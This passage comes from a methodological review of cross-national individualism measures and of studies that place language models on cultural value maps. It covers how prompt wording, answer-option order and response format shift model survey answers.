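| Fragile States Index (higher for weaker states) | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.71 | −0.30 |
| Education | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Western family patterns in 1850 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Historical burden of infectious disease | −0.62 | −0.24 | −0.66 | −0.40 |

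With 52 countries, chance alone often produces partial correlations of up to about 0.28 in either direction, so the values of 0.22 and −0.24 are weak evidence of any relation. Most of the others are clearly larger, so the new index measures more than present income, and Hofstede's scores probably do too.

The score could still measure development in a broader sense, because weak states and short schooling are also part of underdevelopment, and income per head is only a rough measure of the security people have experienced. The result for family patterns is more informative because today's prosperity cannot have caused those patterns. But they correlate at 0.80 with an index of cool, well-watered climates, so the countries that had them have much else in common. The result suggests that differences in individualism have old causes, but it doesn't show what they are.

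This ambiguity also affects how researchers judge which index is better. The supplement compares both indices with 28 outside measures in the same countries, and the new index has the higher correlation with all 28. Akaliyski and colleagues take this as evidence that it is more valid. But nearly all of these measures, such as life expectancy, control of corruption and the rule of law, tend to be better in more developed countries, so an index that measured only development would also do well. Hofstede's scores are at a further disadvantage because many come from surveys around 1970, while the outside measures are recent. Akaliyski and colleagues also found that individualism was not associated with greater selfishness or more competitive beliefs, which helps distinguish it from egoism but not from wealth.

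### Generations and lasting differences between countries

Beugelsdijk and Welzel used data on 495,011 people in 110 countries, born between 1900 and 1999 and interviewed between 1981 and 2014. They looked for WVS and European Values Study questions whose national averages correlated with Hofstede's dimensions, and added some that Hofstede had already used. A factor analysis of 15 such questions gave three dimensions instead of his six: collectivism–individualism, duty–joy and distrust–trust. They then compared five generations on each dimension.

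Younger generations were more individualist and more joyful, to the extent that development had improved living conditions. Trust showed no clear shift. Beugelsdijk and Welzel had expected this because, in their theory, development makes people trust one another more but hierarchical institutions less. The differences between generations are hard to explain if answers only reflect the economy at the time of the interview, since grandparents and grandchildren in one country face the same inflation and unemployment. But these differences do not show that security in childhood is the cause, because younger people have usually also had more schooling. Inglehart's dispute with Duch and Taylor showed how hard it is to separate the effects of schooling and childhood security.

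The evidence is better for individualism than for joy. The individualism dimension combines questions about homosexuality, abortion, private ownership of business, making one's parents proud, and whether employers should prefer their own nationals when jobs are scarce. These questions are mostly about what people approve of or aim for, but two of the five duty–joy items are about how happy respondents are and how much control they have over their lives. A generation may score higher on those two items simply because its members have easier lives.

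Beugelsdijk and Welzel also conclude that roughly half of the variation in national orientations is unique to each country. Suppose, for example, that in both country A and country B, individualism rises by one point whenever income per head rises by 1,000 dollars. At an income of 20,000 dollars, A scores 60 and B scores 45. Development accounts for the rise in both countries, but the 15-point gap remains as they grow richer together. Beugelsdijk and Welzel trace such gaps to causes in the distant past.

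The finding is good evidence that the scores don't measure only development, but weaker evidence that half of the variation reflects values. Anything that stays the same within a country can produce a lasting gap between countries, including how a question is translated, a local habit of choosing the ends of a scale, or how the survey organisation selects respondents.

### What Hofstede's questions ask

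Hofstede's individualism scores come from questions about an ideal job. *New developments in Hofstede's Individualism-Collectivism* (Komisarof and Akaliyski, 2025) lists the six job features that define the original scale. Time for personal or family life, freedom to choose one's own approach to the job, and challenging work are at the individualist end. Training, good physical working conditions, and full use of one's skills are at the collectivist end.

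Brewer and Venaik (2011), in *Individualism–Collectivism in Hofstede and GLOBE*, propose renaming the scale "self-orientation versus work-orientation". They see little connection between the items on training and working conditions and Hofstede's own definition of collectivism, which is about loyalty to a protective group. Answers to these items could also have an economic explanation. An employee in a hot, badly lit office has reason to care about ventilation regardless of loyalty, while someone in a comfortable office may take it for granted and want more free time. If uncomfortable offices are more common in poor countries, employees there will appear more collectivist.

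Brewer and Venaik compared Hofstede's scale with that of GLOBE, a study of culture and leadership in 62 societies. GLOBE measures one kind of collectivism through family ties, with questions such as whether ageing parents generally live with their children. On Hofstede's scale, wanting time for one's family counts as individualist. Brewer and Venaik found that such contradictions cause the two models to relate to economic prosperity in contradictory ways. They suggest calling GLOBE's scale "family collectivism". Even that scale partly measures circumstances, because whether parents live with their children depends on pensions and housing costs as well as on what people think is right.

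The four individualism items in the 2013 version of Hofstede's questionnaire, which researchers now give to language models, had almost no internal consistency in Gerlach and Eriksson's 57-country test. If all four had mainly measured prosperity, their country averages should have risen and fallen together. They did not, so the new score is no better as a measure of development than as a measure of individualism. The item on time for personal life, which is close to one from the IBM survey, should have correlated positively with Hofstede's published scores, but the correlation across 51 countries was −0.20. Although a correlation this small could be chance, it does not support the item.

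Gerlach and Eriksson also compared their results with scores from a meta-analysis by Taras and others, which combined studies from 2000 to 2010. Their results correlated at 0.41 with these scores and at 0.23 with Hofstede's published scores. The same meta-analysis had found that earlier replications matched Hofstede's original scores fairly closely, but later ones matched them less well. This may be because cultures changed or because the questionnaires did. If the 2013 scale had been internally consistent and matched only the recent scores, that would have pointed to cultural change. Because the scale is inconsistent, its poor match with the older scores cannot show which explanation is right.

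### Minkov's revised index

Michael Minkov, a former collaborator of Hofstede, set out to replace Hofstede's individualism scale. *A revision of Hofstede's individualism-collectivism dimension* (Minkov et al., 2017) presents a new index from a survey of 52,974 people in 56 countries. Minkov and his colleagues reviewed earlier studies to find the main cultural differences between rich and developing societies, then used seven questions to measure those differences. This design builds in a strong correlation with wealth, so the correlation isn't independent evidence that wealth makes people individualist.

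None of the questions is about money. Each gives respondents an individualist statement, a collectivist statement and a position between them. For example, they choose between avoiding conflicts and arguing when necessary, or between strictly following religious rules and rarely observing them. Other items are less convincing. Arriving on time counts as individualist because it is thought to show respect for people outside one's own group, but punctuality may also depend on how reliable the local buses are. Wanting fame counts as collectivist, although Komisarof and Akaliyski point out that people may want fame for themselves. Minkov and his co-authors admitted that the part of the index about the treatment of outsiders, which includes punctuality, was not very convincing.

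The revised scores correlate at 0.75 with Hofstede's across 58 countries, but some countries' scores changed a lot. Hofstede gave the United States 91, far above Japan, whereas the revised scores are 60 for the United States and 62 for Japan. This removes one of the best-known examples of two rich countries with very different levels of individualism, so the scores look more like a measure of development. The change is probably still an improvement, because several other studies also place Japan close to the United States, and Akaliyski and colleagues conclude that Hofstede's scores greatly overestimate individualism in English-speaking countries and collectivism in East Asia. After the new index appeared, Minkov argued in *A revision of Hofstede's model of national culture* (2017) that a modern individualism index supersedes Hofstede's, and objected that nobody had fully replicated Hofstede's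 model.

The disagreement about the United States is partly about what individualism means. Minkov and his co-authors count the country's weak welfare system as a sign of collectivism, because people who cannot rely on the state have to rely on their families. American conservatives would call the same system individualist, because it expects people to look after themselves. Under Minkov's definition, a generous welfare state is evidence of individualism, so individualism will almost automatically be closer to north-west European development.

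The Culture Factor, a consultancy long associated with Hofstede's work, replaced his individualism scores with Minkov's on its website on 16 October 2023, while Hofstede's own website kept the old ones. A researcher who compares a language model with "Hofstede's score" for the United States could therefore be using either the old score of 91 or the new score of 60.

### Where countries differ most

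For countries outside the 2015 survey, Minkov later calculated individualism scores from three WVS questions on whether homosexuality, abortion and divorce can be justified. Countries differ unusually widely on such subjects. In the seventh wave of the WVS, with 87,882 respondents in 59 countries, a respondent's country typically accounted for about 31 percent of the variation in answers about sexuality, 26 percent for religion, 13 percent for the economy and 9 percent for science and technology. If national differences came mainly from people reporting economic conditions, we would expect answers to the economic questions to differ most between countries.

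Answers about sexuality are still related to wealth. In the new index by Akaliyski and colleagues, acceptance of other people's life choices, including homosexuality, abortion and divorce, has a correlation of 0.96 with the main component shared by all six parts of the index, and the index rises strongly with income. But whether divorce can be justified is a moral judgement, which a person can't make simply by describing her own standard of living. Modernisation theory explains the link with income better than the idea that people are reporting their circumstances.

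An index that relies heavily on subjects where countries differ widely, such as sexuality and religion, will separate countries well but may miss priorities that most of them share. Answers about the qualities children should learn differ much less between countries, with averages below 10 percent, yet they are arguably closer to general priorities than an opinion on abortion is.

### Whom respondents compare themselves with

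Researchers who compare countries also assume that people everywhere use an answer scale in the same way. Psychologists have questioned this because people may rate themselves against their compatriots, which is known as the reference-group effect. A woman in Cairo who prays daily may call herself moderately religious because her neighbours pray more often, and a woman in Stockholm who attends church a few times a year may give the same answer because her neighbours never go. If everyone answered this way, the averages could hide or even reverse large differences between countries.

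*What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* tested the idea with a question whose answers can be checked against an outside standard. People in the International Social Survey Programme and the WVS had rated their own socio-economic status. If they had compared themselves only with compatriots, the average rating should have been about the same in rich and poor countries. Instead, average ratings had a strong positive correlation with national income. The paper concludes that a label such as "upper class" means the same everywhere, and that researchers can take differences on such scales more or less at face value.

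That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The correlation shows that comparing oneself with compatriots does not cancel large differences in wealth, but such comparisons could still make those differences look smaller than they are. Socio-economic status is also an unusually favourable case, because most people have some idea of how rich their country is but no comparable way of knowing whether they care more about a respected job than people elsewhere do.

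The result also shows that a self-rating can reflect national wealth quite directly. A scale that works the same way everywhere may still measure living conditions, so the test does not settle what an individualism score measures. The reference group is even less certain for language models, because their training text includes self-descriptions by people from many countries, who may have compared themselves with different groups. If a prompt asks a model how religious it is without naming a group for comparison, the researcher cannot tell which comparison the answer reflects.

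## Studies that place language models among countries

Researchers who place a language model among countries usually ask it survey questions, code its answers as they would a person's, and look for the country with the most similar average. If the nearest country is Finland, they often conclude that the model has Western values. Whether that conclusion holds depends on what the prompt asked, whether the questions make sense for a machine, and what being close to a country's average can show.

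### The early studies

*Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein, 2022) tested models that were older than ChatGPT and could only fill in a missing word. Arora and colleagues therefore turned the survey items into sentences with a gap, such as "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is ____". The score was the log probability of "important" minus that of "unimportant". They translated the sentences into 13 languages, each spoken mainly in one country, and compared the scores with those countries' survey results.

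None of the three models (mBERT, XLM and XLM-R) had a statistically significant correlation with Hofstede's scores or the WVS. The correlations ranged from −0.44 to 0.50. With only 13 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be significant, so the test could have missed weak agreement. The models also often disagreed with one another, even though two of them were trained on Wikipedia.

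Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Cross-Cultural Alignment between ChatGPT and Human Societies*, gave ChatGPT the 24 VSM questions, with openings such as "For an average Chinese". For each of five countries, they correlated the model's scores on the six dimensions with Hofstede's. The United States had the highest correlation, 0.70, and China the lowest, −0.77. Neither is statistically significant with six data points, and a different English opening ("In the ... culture setting") changed the Chinese figure to 0.32. They also set the unknown constants in Hofstede's formulas to zero. Other constants could have changed which of the six scores was highest, and therefore the correlations. The United States had the highest correlation with both English openings, but this is weak evidence that ChatGPT was closest to American culture.

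Also in 2023, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic built GlobalOpinionQA, a set of questions from the WVS and the Pew Global Attitudes Survey. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2024) summarises their finding that model answers were most similar to opinions in the United States and some European and South American countries. Naming a country in the prompt moved the answers towards that country's opinions, but the answers could also reflect harmful stereotypes.

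### Five GPT models on the Inglehart–Welzel map

*Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) placed five OpenAI models on the Inglehart–Welzel map: GPT-3, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o. These models were released between May 2020 and May 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

They first rebuilt the map from 393,536 interviews conducted between 2005 and 2022. They applied principal component analysis to individual answers, then averaged the resulting scores for each of 107 countries and territories. The two components explained 39 percent of the variation, compared with 70 percent in the version that starts from national averages, because individual answers also differ within countries.

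Each model then received the ten map items one at a time. The system prompt was "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question." The item followed, with an instruction to give only a number or an option. Tao and colleagues revised these instructions until the models reliably answered in this format. They set the temperature to 0 and ran each prompt once. They also tried nine other descriptions of the respondent, including "a typical person" and "a world citizen". GPT-3 received only the first description, because OpenAI withdrew the model before Tao and colleagues could test the others.

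To score an answer, they compared it with the human answers. Suppose that respondents' average on the God question is 7, with a standard deviation of 3, and a model answers 4. Its standardized answer is (4 − 7) / 3 = −1, or one standard deviation below the average. They did this for all ten items, applied the weights from the human analysis to get two component scores, and converted these to the units of the published map:

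Horizontal position = 1.81 × first component + 0.38

Vertical position = 1.61 × second component − 0.01

Finally, they averaged each model's positions over the ten descriptions and measured the straight-line distance to every country.

GPT-4o was closest to Finland (0.20 map units) and Andorra (0.21), and farthest from Jordan (4.10). GPT-4-turbo was closest to the Netherlands (0.21), GPT-3.5-turbo to Sweden (0.24), and GPT-4 to Australia (0.86). All five models leaned towards self-expression. They differed more on the other axis, where GPT-3 and GPT-4 were close to the global average.

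Later papers sometimes overstate these results. Naming a country in the prompt reduced GPT-4o's average distance from that country from 2.42 to 1.57. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless reports them as showing that all the models resembled Western countries whatever cultural context the prompt specified, and that every model was squarely in the secular and self-expressive quadrant.

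Tao and colleagues suggest that the Western lean may come from the English prompts, the training text or the values of the American developers. Their design could not separate these causes.

### Newer models and the answers of 50,000 Europeans

Some newer models still lean towards self-expression. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the procedure with 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several small Chinese models. All ten models they could place were in the self-expressive half of the map, although changing only the tone of the prompt moved one of them by 2.4 units.

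The evidence on whether a developer's country matters is mixed. Tan, Han and colleagues (*AI models as cultural beings*, 2026) found different cultural perspectives in ChatGPT and China's ErnieBot. Kan, He and colleagues (*Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, 2026) report that Western models favoured autonomy and Chinese models favoured harmony. However, *Faithful or evasive?*, a study of translation, cites an evaluation in which models grouped more by how developers had trained them to behave than by nationality.

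*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) is the most detailed recent comparison. It used 47 questions from the European Social Survey of 2023–24, which 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel had answered. The ten models, counting one twice because it was tested at two levels of reasoning effort, included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 and Mistral Large. The researchers asked each model every question 20 times in English, with no system prompt or assigned role, and used its most frequent answer.

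They measured agreement between a person and a model on one question by dividing the difference between the two answers by the number of options, then subtracting the result from 1. On a scale from 0 to 10, which has 11 options, a person who answers 8 and a model that answers 5 have an agreement of 1 − 3/11 = 0.73. The overall score is the average over the questions that all the models answered.

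Agreement with the models was highest in Sweden and lowest in Bulgaria, a gap of 0.09, or about one point on a scale from 0 to 10. The gaps between social groups were smaller. The largest was 0.05, with Protestants agreeing more than Muslims. People with more education, higher incomes and less religious belief also agreed more. Depending on the model, country alone explained 7 to 28 percent of the variation in individual agreement, at least as much as 15 social characteristics together. Giving every country the same mix of social groups hardly reduced the differences between countries.

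For most models, country explained much less of the agreement on the 21 questions taken from Schwartz's portraits than on the full list. The full list also asks about subjects such as adoption by same-sex couples, climate change and European unification, which are closer to attitudes than to general priorities. A model can therefore resemble Swedes mainly because its answers on public issues match theirs.

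The overall scores are less useful for comparing models. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 0.745, but it often chose the middle of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 10, a model that always answers 5 scores at least 0.55 with everyone, while one that always answers 10 can score as low as 0.09 with some people. Wightman and colleagues found that people's own preference for extreme or moderate answers did not explain the main differences between groups.

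### Three questions that a prompt can ask

These studies differ in whose answers they asked for. Wightman and colleagues gave the model no role, which comes closest to asking what the model itself values. Tao and colleagues asked for the answers of an average human. Cao and colleagues asked about an average person in a named country. Kazemi and colleagues told GPT-4o to respond "as if you are answering the World Values Survey for a citizen of" a named country.

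Suppose the average answer to the question of how important God is in one's life is 7 worldwide and 3 in Sweden. A model could correctly answer 7 when asked to answer as an average human and 3 as a Swede, and still answer 1 for itself because it has no life in which God could matter. A researcher who treated all three answers as the model's own values would place it at three different points on the map, even though its values had not changed.

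Asking a model to answer as an average human or a Swede tests what it knows about people, because surveys supply a correct answer. There is no such answer for the model's own values. Much of the work with 2026 models tests knowledge of countries. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), for example, used 101 WVS questions to test whether naming a country moves the answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models towards that country's. *The Culture Within* (2026) measured distances between countries using the numbers that models compute while processing text. These distances correlated with the countries' distances in the WVS at 0.28 to 0.52. A model can contain this information without sharing any country's values.

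Even when a prompt names a country, it doesn't specify a year. *ChronoCulture* (2026) compared the predictions models made without a specified year with surveys from different years. The newest survey was the best match more often than any other, but in every model, an earlier survey fitted better for more than half of the items. A prediction that seems wrong for a country may therefore be accurate for an earlier year.

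GPT-4o's position near Finland is hard to interpret for a similar reason. A respondent who gave the survey's average answer on all ten items would have component scores of zero and a position of (0.38, −0.01). If GPT-4o had correctly described an average human, it should have been near that point. It may have described the average human inaccurately, perhaps because people in rich countries wrote much of its training text, or it may have given its usual answers despite the role. Tao and colleagues call the result the model's default response, but the prompt did not ask for the model's own view.

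When GPT-4o was prompted as someone born and living in Finland, the distance between its answers and Finland's average rose from 0.20 to 2.43. The same kind of prompt for Jordan reduced the distance to Jordan's average from 4.10 to 0.36. GPT-4o portrayed Finns much less accurately than Jordanians, even though its default answers happened to be close to Finland's average.

Leaving out the role does not fully solve the problem. For the Schwartz portraits, Wightman and colleagues asked the models to "tell me how much each person is or is not like you". A model could still answer by imagining a typical respondent, or give the neutral reply that its developers prefer in an assistant. Frequent answers in the middle of the scale are consistent with a preference for neutral replies, but do not prove it.

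### Map items that presuppose a human life

Some items on the map ask for facts about the respondent's life, which a model cannot supply.

| Map item | Axis | Does it presuppose a human life? |
|---|---|---|
| Own happiness | Survival–self-expression | Yes, a life to be happy about |
| Signing a petition | Survival–self-expression | Yes, a past or possible act |
| Trust in people | Survival–self-expression | Partly, experience of dealing with people |
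| Four national goals | Survival–self-expression | Partly, a country of one's own |
| Whether homosexuality can be justified | Survival–self-expression | No |
| Pride in one's nationality | Traditional–secular | Yes, a nationality |
| Importance of God in one's life | Traditional–secular | Yes, a life for God to matter in |
| Greater respect for authority | Traditional–secular | No |
| Whether abortion can be justified | Traditional–secular | No |
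| Qualities that children should learn | Traditional–secular | No |

All five GPT models leaned in the same direction on the self-expression axis, where four of the five items at least partly presuppose a human life. If a model answers that it has signed a petition, it moves towards self-expression because of something that never happened. If it answers that it would never sign one, which may be accurate for a machine, it moves towards survival. Similarly, a model that answers "not at all proud" of its nationality because it has none gets the same score as a person who dislikes patriotism. These answers can change a model's position on the map without expressing any priority.

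Researchers have tried to avoid such items. Kazemi and colleagues left out questions about happiness and trust in neighbours because the answers depend on personal experience. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) also objects that some WVS questions are "much more about the respondents' experience than about their values". *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the ten themes but has models choose between actions in described situations. The models then don't have to invent a biography, but it is unclear what choice would correspond to a machine's own happiness.

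In Tao and colleagues' study, only GPT-3.5-turbo refused any questions, and those were about homosexuality and abortion, which don't depend on personal history. In Nguyen and Ahmad's study, Llama 3.1 8B refused the same two questions, while AceGPT-7B, a model built for Arabic, refused the one on national pride. Apart from that last case, the refusals look more like caution about sensitive subjects than recognition that a machine has no nationality and has signed no petitions. The prompts may have made models less likely to refuse questions that don't apply to them, since they described the models as human and gave them no way to object.

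Refusals also affect which results researchers can report. Nguyen and Ahmad could not place Llama 3.1 8B or AceGPT-7B on the map. In the European study, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 20.8 percent of requests and DeepSeek V4 refused 1.2 percent. Wightman and colleagues left out eight questions that at least one model never answered, most of them about controversial topics or particular institutions. Countries differ unusually widely on subjects such as sexuality, so leaving out sensitive questions may hide some of the differences that the comparison is meant to find.

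### Why the economic explanation does not carry over

A language model has no childhood, income or living costs, so neither early prosperity nor present living conditions can directly explain its answers. If GPT-4o chooses free speech over fighting rising prices, it is not because falling inflation has made it less worried about money.

The economy can still affect a model indirectly, through the people who write its training text and those who train it. Kazemi and colleagues found some evidence that the amount of text matters. They compared GPT-4o's answers with WVS results for 21 country-language pairs. A language's share of the world's websites accounted for 44 percent of the variance in GPT-4o's error rate and 72 percent in GPT-4-turbo's. But the comparison tested how well the models imitate citizens of a named country, not how they answer by default. Languages of rich countries also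 tend to have a larger share of websites, so something else about those countries could explain part of the relation.

Happiness, trust and tolerance tend to rise together across countries, perhaps because of growing security. But developers might train a model to give tolerant answers without changing its answers about trust, and the map's weights would still combine these answers into one score.

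### What the nearest-country inference assumes

A researcher who concludes from a model's position that it has a country's values must assume that the model's answers express lasting priorities of its own, and that the ten items group together in models as they do in countries. The distance must also be small enough to indicate a match, because some country will always be the nearest. Australia was the nearest to GPT-4, but it was more than four times as far from GPT-4 as Finland was from GPT-4o.

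A model can be close to a country on the map without giving similar answers, because the map reduces ten answers to two numbers. If happiness and trust have equal weights, a happy but distrustful respondent can have the same position as an unhappy but trusting one. Comparing the answers item by item would show whether GPT-4o answered as Finns do or gave different answers that produced a similar position.

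The inference also compares a single respondent with the average of a population. Component scores normally have a standard deviation of 1, so after conversion to map units, individuals in the whole sample would have a standard deviation of 1.81 units horizontally and 1.61 vertically. These are large compared with the 4.10 units between GPT-4o and Jordan. Many people must therefore be closer to another country's average than to their own. If a Jordanian student's answers put her next to Finland, a researcher would conclude only that her ten answers produced a position close to the Finnish average, not that she had Finnish values.

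## Experiments that change the wording, order and format of the questions

A model's place on the map depends on its answers to one particular version of each question. Suppose it calls religion "rather important" when the list of options starts with "very important", but "not very important" when the same list starts with "not at all important". The order of the options helped to produce the first answer, so that answer alone isn't evidence of a value. An answer that stays the same doesn't prove a value either, since the model may only be repeating a reply that its developers trained it to give on religion.

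How much a changed answer matters depends on what the researcher changed. Reordering the options, or labelling them with letters instead of numbers, leaves the meaning of the question unchanged, and no reasonable person would change their view because of it. When the researcher changes the wording, such as by paraphrasing or negating the question, somebody has to judge whether the two versions mean the same thing. "Is euthanasia morally acceptable?" and "Should euthanasia be legal?" are different questions, and a person can consistently answer yes to one and no to the other. A researcher can also change the task, by lengthening the scale, adding a neutral option, asking for reasons first or letting the model write freely. A thoughtful person might then answer differently, so a changed answer is weaker evidence against a stable value. One of the two formats may simply have measured the value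 badly.

### Position and label bias

Suppose a model picks the first option 40 percent of the time, whatever its content. The other 60 percent of the time, its choice depends on the content, and it picks X over Y in 80 percent of those cases. When X comes first, the model chooses it in 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 88 percent of all cases. When X comes second, the model chooses it in 0.60 × 0.80 = 48 percent. A researcher who happened to list X second would report a slight preference for Y.

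Averaging the results from the two orders removes the advantage of the first place and correctly puts X ahead, at 68 percent. But the average understates the preference for X, because the 40 percent of answers that ignore the content now split equally between X and Y. The difference between the two separate figures, 88 − 48 = 40 points, is the size of the position bias, and dividing 48 by 0.60 recovers the original 80 percent. This correction assumes that the bias is equally strong for all questions. If a model defaults to the first option only when it has hardly any preference, applying one correction to every question would exaggerate its strong preferences.

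A model may also favour a label, such as the letter A or the number 1, wherever it appears in the list. Researchers can test this by changing the labels but keeping the answers in the same order. Reversing a numbered scale does not separate this bias from a bias towards a position in the list, because "very important" then moves from first place to last and its number changes from 1 to 4.

In 2024 Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put questions from the American Community Survey, a household survey by the US Census Bureau, to 43 models. According to *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026), they found that the answers depended on the order of the options and varied more than people's answers do. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) reports that correcting for order and labels moved the answers towards a uniform distribution, in which every option is equally likely. In the example above, this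 would mean a position bias close to 100 percent, which leaves almost no preference to recover.

The order of options affects people too, but corrections developed for human surveys are unlikely to work on models' answers. Also in 2024, Tjuatja and colleagues compared nine Llama 2 and OpenAI models on 2,578 pairs of questions. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), the models generally did not show the biases that people show. Training on human feedback made them less sensitive to changes that bias people, but more sensitive to changes that people ignore, such as typing errors.

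The order of the options can also affect models more than people, for whom the effect is generally modest. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the options in a random half of the prompts given to models imitating demographic groups. The average answers under the two orders differed by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and options were chosen more often when they came later.

### Eleven changes to World Values Survey questions

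*Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) tested eleven altered versions of each of 62 questions from the seventh wave of the WVS. Some versions reversed the options, removed "don't know", added or removed a middle category, or ended with a plea not to refuse. Others introduced typing errors, synonyms or a paraphrase of the question, and one combined a paraphrase with reversed options. Nine models answered the original and each altered version of every question 25 times, for a total of 167,400 interviews. The models ranged from the very small Llama 3.2 1B to Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

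All nine models favoured the last option. Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) report in *QSTN* that Llama 3.1 8B chose the same answer more than 20 times as often when that answer was listed last instead of first. Reversing the order also swapped the options' numbers, so part of this may be label bias. The table covers six of the models and four of the changes. It shows the percentage of questions on which a model's 25 answers had exactly the same distribution as on the original version.

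| Model | Reversed options | Random wrong letters | Synonyms | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69 | 68 | 60 | 55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 52 | 58 | 66 |
| Mistral 7B | 68 | 58 | 71 | 53 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 53 | 50 | 71 | 53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 32 | 32 | 16 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0 | 5 | 13 | 2 |

Rupprecht and co-authors conclude that larger models are generally more robust. The difference is very large within the Llama family. But Mistral 7B, with a tenth of the parameters, did better than Llama 3.3 70B on reversed options, so something other than size must also matter.

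Requiring identical distributions is a strict test, and it partly measures how random a model's answers are. Suppose a model chooses "important" 60 percent of the time and "not important" 40 percent of the time. If a researcher asks it the same question 25 times in each of two rounds, the counts will match only about 12 percent of the time. A small model can therefore fail even if the altered wording had no effect on its answers. The results for reversed options are more convincing, because the answers moved in one direction.

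Scale length also affected the models' answers. Six of the nine models chose the middle category significantly more often when a five-point scale offered one, and eight did so on an eleven-point scale. This affects comparisons such as the one by Wightman and colleagues, whose measure of agreement favours middle answers.

### Factual and belief questions

If models also change their answers to factual questions when the format changes, the problem may be with multiple choice in general. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared three sets of questions that have correct answers (two of school and exam questions, one about cultural knowledge) to three sets about opinions or values, including WVS items. They used models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families at temperature 0, but did not give the exact versions. For each question they calculated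 consistency, the share of prompt variants that received the most common answer. If a model answers "agree" to six of eight variants, its consistency is 0.75.

| Change | Factual questions | Belief questions |
|---|---|---|
| Option order | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling errors | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
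| Near synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

Averaged over all the changes, consistency was 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for belief questions. Kamal and her co-authors point out that knowing the answer to a factual question can keep a model choosing the same option, whereas on a belief question the model may treat the layout or labels as a hint about how to respond.

The figures for option order should be treated with caution. Taken at face value, the consistency of 0.328 for belief questions would mean that models hardly respond to the content, since a model that always chose the first option would score 0.25 if four options were rotated through that place. But even the factual figure is surprisingly low, since a model that can answer a factual question should pick the right option in any position. In the method section, the researchers explain how they matched answers after changing the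 labels. They also mention tracking the correct answer when they reordered options, but belief questions have no correct answer. If they compared the letters instead of the content of the options, a model that gave the same answer in a new position would have been counted as changing it.

Paraphrasing affected the answers much less here than in the WVS experiment by Rupprecht and colleagues, probably because Kamal and colleagues paraphrased the instruction, while the earlier experiment paraphrased the survey question. The high scores for wording here therefore do not show that a model would give the same answer if a question about abortion or trust were worded differently.

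Negating a question can show whether a respondent favours a particular answer, such as "yes" or "no", regardless of what is asked. A respondent who agrees that abortion can be justified should disagree that it can never be justified. People tend to agree with statements whatever their content, which survey researchers call acquiescence. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* cites a 2025 study by Braun that used 37,975 variations of questions about legal texts, with openings such as "do you agree" and "don't you agree". In English, models leaned towards "no", the opposite of acquiescence. Those questions were classification tasks, but the same lean in a value survey would make a model seem to oppose whatever a statement proposes.

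### Shifts compared with differences between countries

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether such shifts are large enough to disrupt comparisons between models and countries. The five models, since surpassed by newer ones, were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They answered 180 four-option questions from GlobalOpinionQA, with answers from 15 countries for comparison. In separate tests, the researchers reversed the order of the options and asked for the full text of an option instead of its number. Each model answered three times at temperature 0.

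Khan and colleagues converted the four options to 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. On this scale, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, about a third of the gap between adjacent options. All five models changed their answers significantly with the format, often by more than 0.114. A researcher who used only one format could therefore have matched a model with the wrong country because of the order of the options.

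The result is less informative about how erratic models are compared with people. National averages lie close together because each combines many people who disagree, whereas one person who changes a single answer by one step shifts by 0.33. Khan and colleagues did not have people answer the questions in both formats. The size of the shifts is also unclear. The paper describes its measure as the difference between two averages, but the formula first multiplies each average by its share of the answers. If the shares were equal, this would halve the difference, so the true shifts would be twice as large as reported.

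The same team tested models for cultural preferences in a hiring task. GPT-4o wrote two versions of cover letters for technology jobs in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, producing 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The models either compared the two letters or rated each separately, with or without giving reasons first. They also used scales of four, five or six points, and answered as a hiring manager, a career coach or a job applicant.

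Of the 24 comparisons (four changes on six dimensions), 14 were statistically significant. Asking for two or three sentences of reasons had an effect of 0.77 on long-term orientation and 0.49 on indulgence, but only 0.015 on power distance. Changing the length of the scale never had an effect above 0.09. A model may judge the letters more carefully when it gives reasons first, so the large effects do not show whether the answer with reasons or the one without is closer to a lasting priority.

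The roles were also less interchangeable than Khan and colleagues intended. The hiring manager's prompt mentioned an organisation "focused on improvement and progress", which is a reason to choose a letter with a long-term outlook. The role mattered most on the long-term orientation dimension. A model might also choose a letter because it is better written, which has little to do with culture.

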